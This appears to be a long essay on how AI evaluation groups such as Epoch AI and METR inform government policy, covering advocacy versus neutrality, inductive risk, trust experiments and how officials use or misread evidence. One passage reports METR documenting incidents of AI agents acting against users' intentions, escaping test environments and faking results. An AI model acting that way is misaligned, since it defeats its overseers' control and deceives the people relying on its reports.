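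Because of this rule, ministers who disagree about AI can all use Epoch AI's figures without seeming to endorse a programme. But people who spent three months estimating a law's effects may well know which version would work best, and the rule stops Epoch AI from officially advising governments on that. Letting staff give personal opinions only partly solves this, because Epoch AI is small and a journalist who quotes the director's private view will probably name Epoch AI too. Epoch AI could reduce the confusion by asking anyone working on a government's question to keep their opinion on it private until the government has decided.

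METR recommends policies openly. In March 2025, METR's *Response to Request for Information* proposed four priority actions after the White House requested ideas for its AI Action Plan. It advised the government to help developers improve their security, lead the creation of standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, measure how far AI was automating AI research, and prepare possible interventions, such as compulsory reporting of large training runs. Much of the advice is worded as something to "consider", such as "consider directing" an agency to write standards, but it is still a set of recommendations.

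That was at least the fifth American government consultation METR had answered since June 2023, according to its list of updates. METR has since continued to press for changes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

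METR tests models and investigates incidents, so much of its advice would increase demand for the kind of work it does. The advice may still be right, since people who do this work are well placed to notice gaps in what is measured. But an official should read it as they would read an auditor's case for compulsory audits, and ask someone outside the field whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

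Apollo Research has also made recommendations to the US government. *Our work advancing scientific understanding to foster an effective international evaluation ecosystem* summarises its advice to NIST, including that AI companies be required to collect data on incidents and harms. Apollo also proposed using that data to "evaluate the evaluators". If a model caused harm after passing its tests, someone would review whether the tests had been any good. This proposal deserves more credit than a general call for testing, because Apollo's own work would be among the first reviewed.

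The International AI Safety Report's approach is closer to Epoch AI's. The Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the report as a synthesis of evidence that makes no specific policy recommendations (*International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the experts had full discretion over the content. Such a varied panel would struggle to agree on policy, so avoiding recommendations probably helped its members agree on the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, can take positions in his own name, as he did when he supported revising the EU's compute threshold.

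### Pielke's four roles

The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. gave the best-known account of these choices in *The Honest Broker* (2007), which distinguishes four roles an expert can play. The right-hand column shows what an expert in each role might do for a ministry worried about AI and hacking.

| Role | What the expert does | On AI and hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research and leaves others to find a use for it | Publishes a study of how models learn to write code |
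| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions that officials ask | Reports how often a particular model completed a simulated attack |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one option, or for fewer options | Urges the ministry to require tests before release |
| Honest broker | Sets out the options, including some that nobody asked about | Compares required tests, faster patching, limits on access and doing nothing |

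Pielke accepts that democracies need issue advocates, but he objects to "stealth" issue advocacy, in which an expert claims to be reporting only the science while using it to push a policy. An official who believes this claim never learns that there was a choice to make. The public also comes to see scientific disputes as political ones, and each side finds its own experts.

On this view, METR's open recommendations are more honest than a neutral-sounding report that allows only one conclusion. Epoch AI's rule doesn't prevent stealth advocacy and could encourage it. An analyst who badly wants a policy but isn't allowed to say so can still choose a baseline, scenarios and a chart title that favor it. The rule works only if colleagues check those choices as strictly as they check for the word "should".

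The appropriate role depends on how much people agree. Pielke contrasts a town deciding how to respond to an approaching tornado with a town deciding about abortion. Everyone wants to survive the tornado, so a forecast practically settles what to do. Data can't settle the abortion question, because people disagree about what matters. Whether a hospital's chatbot leaks patient records is like the tornado question, and the hospital needs little more than an accurate answer. Whether to restrict models that anyone can download is more like the abortion question, because it sets security against openness and competition. A ministry facing that kind of question needs a broker, or several advocates who disagree with each other and are open about their advocacy.

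Pielke thinks that honest brokering usually takes a committee of people with different backgrounds. Few measurement groups have that range. An expert in testing models may not know what a licensing scheme costs or how quickly hospitals can patch their software, and will tend to leave out the options they know least about. A small group may therefore do better to act as a science arbiter and let the ministry assemble the options. But even a committee can't list every option, and leaving one out can influence a decision as much as recommending another.

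### How much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, even when they aren't advocating a policy. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that we should demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

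Suppose a department asks whether a new model can help someone attack a company's network. The testers think there is a 30% chance that the model would give a real attacker significant help. Whether they should write "can" depends on the cost of a false alarm (F) and the cost of missing a real danger (M). If those are the only costs, writing "can" is the better choice when:

probability of danger > F / (F + M)

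If missing a danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, testers should write that a model "can" do something dangerous when they put the probability above 10%. If a false alarm would be four times as bad as a miss, perhaps because the department would block a useful product, the threshold is 80%. When the evidence puts the probability between the two, testers should write "can" in the first case and that they have not shown that it can in the second. Either wording depends on a judgement about how bad each error would be, which the department may not share.

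Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let other people decide what to do. He also pointed out that one hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. A department, for example, might warn hospitals about the model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 5%, because an unnecessary warning does little harm, but restrict the model only if the chance is above 60%. At 30% it should issue the warning but not restrict the model, so a verdict of just "dangerous" or "safe" would be wrong for one of the two decisions.

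Rudner had anticipated this reply. An analyst who reports 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. The analyst can give a range instead, but then has to decide how wide to make it. Rudner is right, but this problem is less serious than the original one, because reporting 30% when the right figure is 25% will change far fewer decisions than writing "can" instead of "cannot".

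Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended Rudner's argument to the risky choices scientists make before they write a conclusion, when they choose a method and decide how to classify what they see. One of her examples is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Other pathologists later re-examined the study's liver slides and disagreed about which showed tumours. A panel sponsored by the paper industry, which released dioxin, counted fewer than the earlier reviewers. Reporting a probability doesn't remove such choices, because the probability depends on them.

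AI testers make similar choices about how often to run a test. Kimi K3, for example, completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. From that result alone, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, the testers had a 35% chance of seeing all ten attempts fail. With 50 attempts, the chance of seeing no successes falls to 0.5%. More attempts cost more money, so the number testers choose reflects how much they fear missing a danger.

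Gregor Betz defended the older ideal in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can make a claim as certain as anything in ordinary life by reporting what they did, under what conditions, and what they don't know. "Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts" is such a claim, because its truth doesn't depend on anyone's view of hacking. But hedging can also make a claim useless. "The model may help some attackers in some circumstances" is beyond doubt, but it doesn't distinguish the model from a search engine.

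Departments often require particular words, too. British intelligence analysts use a scale on which "highly unlikely" means 10–20% and "unlikely" means 25–35%. An analyst whose estimate is 22% has to round it up or down. Katie Steele argued in 2012 that advisers make value judgements when they convert their beliefs into a standard scale, because they have to consider which error would be worse. In this case, the analyst can avoid most of the difficulty by printing the number beside the word.

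Jeffrey and Betz seem to be right about the last step of an analysis, and Douglas about the earlier ones. Instead of saying that a model "can" do something, a group can nearly always report a result, a probability and the test conditions, and let the department set the threshold. But it can't choose a test without deciding what is worth testing for. Douglas separates such judgments from advocacy by letting values help decide how much evidence is enough, but not replace evidence. A tester who is very worried about cyberattacks may reasonably run 50 attempts instead of ten, but may not count a failed attempt as a success.

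### Choosing what to measure

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, wrote in its report *Measuring Up* that measuring AI governance is "inherently political" (quoted in Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). The institute says that decisions about what to measure "reflect societal priorities and values". It was discussing whether rules and oversight work, which is harder to define than whether a model can complete an attack. Someone has to decide whether a successful rule is one that reduces harm, protects rights or builds public trust, and a rule can do one without the others.

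The argument also applies to AI capabilities, but less completely. The EU AI Office set priorities when it allotted €2 million in its tender to cyber offence and €1.2 million to harms to society at large. METR's time horizon mostly covers software tasks, so a minister who follows it will learn more about programmers' work than about nurses' work. But politics mainly affects which tests exist and which results people hear about, because once someone has chosen a test, the number of attacks a model completes is the same whoever counts them.

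The institute makes a similar complaint about studies of AI and productivity. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* reports that positive results often get more attention than contradictory or null ones. Companies that fund studies or supply the tools can also influence what researchers study and how they present it. The institute's Matt Davies warned that productivity claims "are influencing major government decisions", according to Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. If ten groups test an AI tool and only the three with good results publish, a department that reads all three reports carefully will still overestimate how well the tool works.

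A measurement group can reduce the bias that comes from choosing what to measure by letting the client or a wider panel choose the question, and by listing the important things it did not measure. Reporting its own results neutrally does not remove this bias. For example, a briefing on a model's hacking ability might add that nobody tested whether the model also helps network defenders, so that officials don't mistake the missing evidence for a finding of no benefit.

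The Ada Lovelace Institute also campaigns. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute wants a dedicated British regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. The institute praises UK AISI's technical skill but says AISI's tests are not connected to any regulatory action. An official can easily tell the description of UK AISI from the proposal for a regulator, because the institute labels the proposal as its own.

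### Does neutral testing mislead?

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, makes nearly the opposite objection in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, arguing that measurement groups say too little. Leading experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, yet Alfour found almost no mention of extinction on the websites of METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI. He says people take this silence as "neutral confirmation that the situation is not urgent". He would rather the groups' staff and donors warned the public and politicians directly.

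Alfour also thinks that evaluations only make sense if a law stops companies from releasing dangerous models, and that evaluators have drawn money and attention away from passing such laws. He thinks evaluators reverse the burden of proof, too. If experts seriously disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, he says, its makers should have to show that it won't. In his view, evaluators instead let development continue until somebody outside the company shows that a particular model is dangerous.

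Several people who replied to his post objected that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exist, and one thought evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed. Others argued that legislators find it easier to require an existing test than to demand safety in general and leave the details for later. Alfour is right that a test does little if nobody has to act on the result, but his claim that no suitable law exists is too strong. The EU now has powers to act, and it has hired METR and others to build tests for that purpose.

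Counting one word also makes the charge of silence look stronger than it is. METR says it studies whether developers of AI agents are "on track to lose control" of them, and that humanity could lose control of systems more capable than people, which should not reassure readers. However, Alfour is right that people read too much into evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* was necessary because some people believed METR had audited GPT-4 and Claude. METR called its early tests of those models informal pilots or research collaborations, carried out under nondisclosure agreements, and denied that they provided meaningful oversight.

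Alfour is right that a neutral tone can hide a value judgement about the burden of proof. "We found no evidence that the model is dangerous" sounds like permission to release it only if the reader assumes that models are safe until proven otherwise. A tester can avoid taking sides by saying, "We did not show that the model is dangerous, and our tests could not have shown that it is safe." The government can then decide who bears the burden of proof.

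A commenter replying to Alfour went further than he did, suggesting that evaluators might be more cooperative if they selectively shared information that made people worry more. The commenter argued that powerful people will one day wish someone had pushed them to take AI seriously, so a reassuring fact does not help them, but admitted that this reasoning is not a solid basis for decisions. This is a frank case for what Pielke calls stealth advocacy, and it must tempt many analysts who believe that a catastrophe is near.

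Selective sharing would also make the group's warnings less informative. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. A test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. One alarming result from a group that publishes everything should raise the official's estimate to 80%. Suppose instead that the group runs three independent tests and, if any are alarming, publishes just one of the alarming results. Even a safe model will produce at least one alarming result 49% of the time. An official who knows how the group works should raise the estimate only to 67%, although the group did three times as much testing. An official who doesn't know will be misled, and will trust the group less after finding out.

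### Asking for evidence as a way to delay

A group that reports only what it can support may produce a long list of uncertainties, which opponents of a policy can use to delay it. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn of this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used a similar tactic for decades by asking for more proof. The paper argues that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, especially new or hard-to-measure ones. AI companies also control much of the evidence, so a government that waits for it may be relying on the companies it might regulate to provide it.

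They propose that governments first regulate to gather information. They list 15 policy goals that would help governments and outside researchers find and study AI risks, such as better documentation and access for outsiders. A government doesn't need proof that a model is dangerous before asking what its developer knows. These duties burden developers, but far less than a ban would, and they produce the evidence needed to decide on stricter rules.

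Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who made the case for evidence-based AI policy in *Science* in July 2025, agree with much of this. They give the same examples of tobacco and fossil fuels, and they want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also describe the "evidence dilemma" identified by the International AI Safety Report, in which acting early may produce useless rules and waiting may leave people exposed.

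The two papers differ more in their main concerns. Bommasani and colleagues want evidence to be credible and actionable, and they emphasise marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. They favour measures that would help even if the AI risk turned out to be small, such as better network security, which protects hospitals against human hackers as well as AI. Casper and his co-authors worry more about risks that leave no evidence until it is too late. Requiring evidence of marginal harm before acting on an unprecedented risk could delay action indefinitely.

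Both papers imply that "we need more evidence" is incomplete advice, though neither gives a measurement group a reason to exaggerate. A group that gives this advice should also say which study would settle the question, how long it would take, what it would cost, and what could happen in the meantime. For example, the group could tell a minister that a six-month study of 200 volunteers would show whether the model helps amateurs, and that two stronger models will probably come out before it ends. The minister could then decide whether to wait for the study, instead of using "more research is needed" as an excuse to delay.

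### Does advocacy cost trust?

Epoch AI's rule depends on the belief that recommendations would make people trust its data less. Some experimental evidence bears on this, almost all of it from outside AI.

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 American adults a statement by a fictional climate scientist. Each person saw one of six versions, ranging from a report of a recent finding to a recommendation of a specific policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. They found him less credible when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists in general didn't differ significantly between the groups.

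This is mildly good news for those who advocate openly, but each version had only about 200 readers, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust. The nuclear result suggests that the particular policy matters more than the act of recommending one. Some of the same researchers ran a related experiment with 2,453 Americans, covering flu, marijuana, severe weather and climate change. Recommending a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some versions and lowered it in one.

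Taking sides in party politics seems to be much more damaging. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election, and Floyd Zhang (2023) later ran a preregistered experiment with about 4,260 Americans to measure the effect. He told some of them about the endorsement and others about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, and also trusted scientists in general less. They were about 38% less likely to ask for the journal's articles on vaccines when he offered them. Biden supporters' trust barely changed. The endorsement seems to have changed few opinions of either candidate.

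Later work supports the same distinction. Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg (2024) asked about 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate the credibility of fictional academics whose social media posts varied in political content. Respondents found the neutral academics most credible. Credibility fell further as the political posts became stronger, especially among readers with opposing political views.

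Disclosing values may also make a scientist less credible. In experiments by Kevin Elliott and colleagues (2017), it sometimes did, depending on whether readers shared the scientist's values and whether his conclusion went against them. When Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated one of these experiments in 2022 with nearly 1,000 people, the scientist's particular values seemed to matter more than whether he disclosed them. Readers trusted a scientist who cared about public health more than one who cared about economic growth. These studies suggest that disclosing values won't always increase trust, but they are too little evidence to justify hiding them.

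It is unclear how much of this applies to officials. The participants judged a stranger from a single message. An official may work with a measurement group for years, can ask it questions, and may have colleagues who can check its figures, so one recommendation should matter less. But officials work for politicians, and a minister may refuse a supplier that has campaigned against the government, however good its data. The White House's attacks on evaluators with ties to effective altruism suggest that some officials react to perceived allegiance much as Zhang's participants did.

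People in office can be biased readers too. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave data on public services to 954 Danish politicians. The politicians were more likely to misread the data when it contradicted their views, and giving them more evidence made the problem worse. Avoiding recommendations doesn't guarantee a group a fair reading, but it gives hostile readers one less reason to dismiss the figures.

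METR recommends policies and has still kept an audience on both sides of American politics. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named Ajeya Cotra, of METR's staff, as a speaker at a bipartisan briefing on 16 September 2026. The other speakers were Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, both prominent in warning about AI. Two weeks later METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, said that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". METR didn't choose the hearing's title, "Rogue AI", which had already framed the subject.

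Two appearances are weak evidence of trust, but they fit the experiments. Recommending incident investigations to whoever asks is more like recommending carbon limits, as in Kotcher's experiment, than like *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden. The safest course for a measurement group is to stay out of elections and to expect any loss of trust from a policy recommendation to depend on how divisive the policy is. A policy that both parties want today may divide them next year.

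### Tests for hidden advocacy

Readers can check how an analyst made choices, even though they can't see the analyst's motives. One test is whether the group would have published a finding if it had pointed the other way, and the best evidence is a record of publishing inconvenient results. In 2025, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The result was awkward for METR because it had recently reported rapid progress in AI, and many of its researchers believe that progress will continue.

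METR (2025) later explained how it chose the title of the main chart. It considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup", because the evidence that the developers had overestimated how much time AI would save them was stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. That title would also have been more comfortable. METR decided that it understated a real result, so it built the title around the slowdown and added details of who the developers were and what they worked on. One reason it gave was that its own view of AI might be wrong, in which case playing down the slowdown would mislead people.

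The American testing centre does much worse on this test, because its assessment named Kimi K3 but not the American models alongside it. The assessment may be accurate, but a reader can't tell whether a named American model would have looked worse, or whether the government would have let anyone know. A group without a long record can pass the test in advance by announcing what it will measure and promising to publish whatever it finds.

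Another test is whether the analyst has costed the rival options. Suppose a briefing claims that compulsory tests before release would have caught seven of last year's ten worst incidents, at a cost of £20 million. Suppose also that compulsory incident reporting would have caught five of them for £2 million, or that companies have already fixed the causes of four. A briefing that leaves this out is in effect a recommendation, even if its own figures are accurate. The analyst should also include the costs of doing nothing, and a reader should be suspicious if the briefing lists benefits for the preferred option and only problems for the others.

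It also helps to ask whether the analyst would accept equally good evidence for the opposite claim. Someone who dismisses METR's trial because it had only 16 developers should also be wary of a trial of 16 developers in which AI made them faster. Officials can ask a supplier what result would have changed its conclusion. An analyst who can't think of one is probably not relying on the evidence.

Finally, a reader can check whether the analyst has named the value choices in the report. In a report on hacking, these would include what counts as significant help, how many attempts the testers made and why, and which error they tried hardest to avoid. A group might write: "We made 50 attempts because we thought it worse to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. A reader who thinks the opposite should give less weight to a single success." Officials who disagree with that judgement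 can then correct for it, which they can't do if the group writes only that the model "can" carry out an attack.

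## Finding out whether the evidence was used, and used correctly

An official may never read a careful briefing, or may read it and misquote it. Groups tend to report their influence as "impact", which can mean that an official read the work, that somebody cited it, that it changed a belief, or that it changed a decision. Showing that each of these happened takes different evidence.

| Claim | What would show it | What people often offer instead |
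|---|---|---|
| An official read it | Questions from the official about a detail in it | Website visits and downloads |
| Somebody cited it | The reference, and the sentence it supports | A total that mixes newspapers with ministries |
| It changed a belief | The official's own estimate, written down before and after | A remark that the work was helpful |
| It changed a decision | Drafts from before and after, with a record of the reason | A decision that happens to agree with it |

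Changed decisions are the hardest effect to show, because someone has to know what the government would have done without the evidence. They are also a risky measure of success. A ministry that learns its compute threshold covers 12 developers and keeps the threshold may still have used the evidence well. If a group counts only changed decisions, its staff have a reason to advocate for change. A safer measure is whether the official understood the finding and considered it before deciding.

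### Epoch AI's impact report

Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) lists 107 notable mentions, twice as many as the year before, and 987,000 active website users, more than four times as many. These figures show that Epoch AI reached far more people, but they don't separate officials from journalists, investors and students.

The Federal Reserve note contains one of four mentions that Epoch AI picked out to illustrate its influence. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) compares how well prepared countries are for AI. The mention is good evidence that someone at the central bank found the data useful, but the note doesn't announce a decision. The International Energy Agency, whose report also mentions Epoch AI, advises governments rather than deciding for them. The agency is influential, since the German government later used its forecast that the world's data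 centres will need about 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030. But the mention doesn't show that Epoch AI's data affected that forecast.

Epoch AI also publishes ten testimonials from its impact survey, none of them from a government official. Several people say they often cite Epoch AI or use its material in talks. Two describe uses closer to a decision. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving says Epoch AI's reports supplied many of the values for an analysis behind its AI grants. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind says the company uses the method behind Epoch AI's capability index to understand its internal models, which supports "a wide variety of decision-making". Both are in a position to know, but Coefficient Giving is Epoch AI's main donor and Google DeepMind paid for the method.

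Even if all ten testimonials were disinterested, they would not show how often Epoch AI's work matters, because Epoch AI chose which answers to print and doesn't say how many people it asked.

Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of influence, because officials may act on a private briefing they never cite, or cite a figure that supports what they already believed. For instance, The Decoder reports that a German expert commission used Epoch AI's data to count notable AI models from 2023 to 2025, and found nine from Germany and 250 from the US. The commission had already identified Germany's weakness in AI in 2022, so the new count supported its view without changing it.

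Epoch AI completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, few enough that it could ask all the clients what they decided and whether the work made a difference. It could then publish the totals, including how many projects made no difference, without naming clients who wanted privacy.

### From a database to a German target

The German study in Epoch AI's report lets readers trace a measurement most of the way to a government decision. In *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) used Epoch AI's database of chip clusters to estimate that Germany had less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity. They disclosed that the database covered only about 10–20% of the global total.

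The study then described three strategies and calculated how much electrical capacity each would need by the end of 2028. Using AI in some parts of the economy and government would take 0.8 gigawatts (GW), using it in all parts would take 3.4 GW, and training leading German models as well would take 5.9 GW. These figures are consequences of policy choices, which depend on what Germany wants. But the study also made six recommendations, including faster planning approval and cheap, reliable power.

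The KIRA Center, where two of the three authors work, submitted the study to the digital ministry's consultation in September 2025. It later declared the submission in Germany's public register of lobbying, as Lobbyregister's *Ausbau von KI-Rechenkapazität* (2026) records. There is nothing wrong with this, but it shows that a group's rule against advocacy can't bind the people who use its data. Epoch AI does not lobby, yet its data supported a lobbying document in the same year that Epoch AI released it.

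On 18 March 2026 the German government adopted its data centre strategy (Bundesregierung, *Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, 2026), which aims to at least double the country's data centre capacity by 2030 and at least quadruple its capacity for AI. Officials cited the KIRA study but changed its meaning. They wrote that KIRA "expects" AI data centres to reach between 0.8 and 5.9 GW by 2028, depending on the level of ambition, when the study had set out what three strategies would need and had not made a forecast.

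Officials then wrote that KIRA put the need at 4.2 GW, which is not the figure for any of the three strategies. The number may come from the October version, in which Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025) refer to a "forecast" gap in demand. If so, KIRA's wording may have led officials to treat its numbers as predictions.

The study doesn't seem to have determined the target. The government took its main figures from the Borderstep Institute, which put Germany's data centre capacity at 2,980 megawatts (MW), nearly 500 MW of it for AI. Four times 500 MW is 2 gigawatts (GW), which Borderstep already expected Germany to have by 2030. KIRA's middle strategy would have needed 3.4 GW about a year earlier.

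The starting figure matters more than either forecast. In a footnote, officials gave Deloitte's estimate that Germany already had 1.6 GW of data centres that could in principle run AI. Quadrupling that would mean 6.4 GW, more than three times the target based on Borderstep's figure. A reader who remembers only "quadruple" won't know which target the government has promised.

KIRA may still have had some influence. The government argued that the forecasts, including KIRA's, showed a great need for expansion despite their differences. But according to Morgan Lewis' *German Government Adopts National Data Center Strategy* (2026), the non-binding strategy delivers on commitments in the 2025 coalition agreement, which predates the study. The public record therefore shows that officials read and cited the study, but not that it changed their decision. A draft of the strategy from before the consultation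 might show whether it did.

In July 2026 opposition members of parliament asked how the government would measure progress. The government replied in *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that it had deliberately set the target in electrical capacity, because this is the international standard and easiest to compare. However, if chips did twice as much computing per watt by 2030, four times the power would provide eight times the computing. The government will review its measures every year, but it does not plan to check whether the original figures were right until the end of the parliamentary term.

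### What experiments on officials suggest

Researchers have run experiments and followed up on trials to find out how often evidence changes policy, which case studies can't show. None of the three studies below concerns AI.

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a convention in late 2016, shortly before their terms began. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local presenter explained in plain language what earlier trials had found, took questions and handed out a printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

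The researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the group without invitations, 32% were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points, but with a standard error of 5.3 points, the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 21. The average gain was about four points across everyone invited, including those who didn't attend. The mayors' tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the information had probably spread within town halls.

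This is encouraging, but the letters were cheap and politically easy to send. The presenter also showed the mayors an example letter and explained which features worked, which comes close to a recommendation. Hjort and colleagues admit that recommending the letters without evidence might have worked as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a group can influence policy by reporting facts alone.

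*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines whether governments used evidence from their own trials. Thirty American cities had run 73 trials of changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. Two to six years after the trials, the researchers contacted every department involved and found that cities had adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases.

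The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had seemed to make things worse. The most important factor was whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted 14 of 21 changes to existing messages (67%), but only six of 52 new messages (12%). Experts had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues think the most likely explanation is organisational inertia, since editing an existing letter is much easier than finding someone to send a new one.

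Officials can also misjudge evidence they read. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at development bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid organisation staff. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, saw results from hypothetical studies, and then gave new probabilities. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the width of the confidence intervals and whether the results were better or worse than each person had expected.

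People changed their minds more after good news and paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. Together, these biases could leave them with a range of uncertainty 31% narrower than the evidence justified. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, although they started out more confident and knew less about the programmes. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues found no bias towards good news among Brazilian officials, so that bias is less certain, but those officials also gave too little extra weight to larger studies.

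The most useful lesson for a measurement group is probably to fit its figures into something the government already does. A count of developers above a compute threshold is more likely to be used if it feeds into the European Commission's review of that threshold than if it arrives as a new quarterly memo. The German government plans to update its data centre strategy every year, which gives a group a regular date to aim for. New ministers may be worth briefing before they settle on their plans, as the mayors were.

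Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of a result's precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. A tester could therefore write "one success in ten attempts" before giving the interval. A short printed summary also lets an official pass on the finding without explaining it from memory. It is unknown whether any of this works for AI policy, where passing a licensing law is a much bigger step than sending a reminder letter.

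### Four common misreadings

METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, but it is easy to mistake for the time a model can work alone. Zeroshot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* defines task length correctly, then says that METR asks "How long can the model keep working on its own?" A reader could wrongly conclude that a model with a 40-hour horizon can work for a week without supervision.

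Even specialists can omit part of the definition. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the measure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", which leaves out the 50% success rate. An official may well learn about the measure from a summary like this page or Zeroshot Press's, though neither is a government document. Signs of the mistake include words such as "unattended", or a time horizon without a success rate. The group can prevent it by giving officials a full sentence to copy, and can send the same sentence as a correction if a department gets it wrong.

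People also mistake test scores for measures of job performance. METR explains on its website that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, so its estimates of how long people need for them are closer to a new hire's times than to those of someone who knows the project. One of the original study's main authors wrote in January 2026, in a list of limitations published by METR, that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate, because each failure may take longer to fix even if the model needs help half as often. He also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee.

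A document has probably made this mistake if it converts a score directly into a number of jobs or a sum of money saved. The group should put the closest evidence from real work beside the score, such as Epoch AI's finding that none of six models met the standard for its own employees. If no such evidence exists, the group should say so in the same paragraph.

People who quote an estimate often leave out its range. The German strategy gives 4.2 GW without a range, although KIRA's three strategies differ by a factor of seven. METR originally gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The METR author wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Within six weeks, METR's larger set of tasks had raised the estimate by about half an hour. Anyone who quotes the minutes but not the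 interval has misunderstood the estimate. METR could make this mistake less likely by putting "about five hours, but possibly two or 20" in the headline and leaving the exact figures for the data file.

Governments can keep using old figures after the relevant policy has changed. In its July 2026 reply, the German government used a January 2025 forecast that the country's data centres would need 31 TWh of electricity in 2030. They used about 21.3 TWh in 2025. If the government doubles capacity as planned and electricity use rises in proportion, they will need about 43 TWh, over a third more than the forecast. More efficient equipment or idle capacity could reduce the difference, but the forecast predates the doubling target and so can't account for it. The government gave the forecast's date, which lets readers spot the problem.

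An expiry date would help more. A time-horizon estimate might expire four months after publication, and the electricity forecast might expire when the government changes its capacity target. The department would then have to ask for a new figure or explain why it was keeping the old one.

Some errors need only a quick correction. In the introduction to their questions, the German members of parliament gave the country's data centre capacity as just under 3 megawatts, but the strategy gives 2,980 megawatts. The government answered all 12 questions without correcting the figure. A comparison would have exposed the error, since the strategy counts about 100 German data centres with more than 5 megawatts each.

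Groups make mistakes too, and a correction on their own website may not reach the people who need it. When METR corrected a calculation mistake in March 2026, it added a dated entry to its update log. An official who had copied a figure in February would have had no reason to look there. A group should keep a list of the departments it has briefed and write to them when a figure changes, giving the old and new numbers and saying whether the difference could affect their decision.

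### A follow-up routine

DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes. The employees rated priority from decision-makers highly, and rated simple reminders and stronger evidence lowest. A group should therefore agree on the follow-up with someone senior enough to act on it. The department should also name a second contact in case the first one leaves.

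| When | Measurement group | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Asks which decision the figure will inform, and when | Writes down its own estimate and the option it currently prefers |
| On delivery | Sends one page with the finding, range, date, expiry date and a sentence to quote | Files the page with the papers for the decision |
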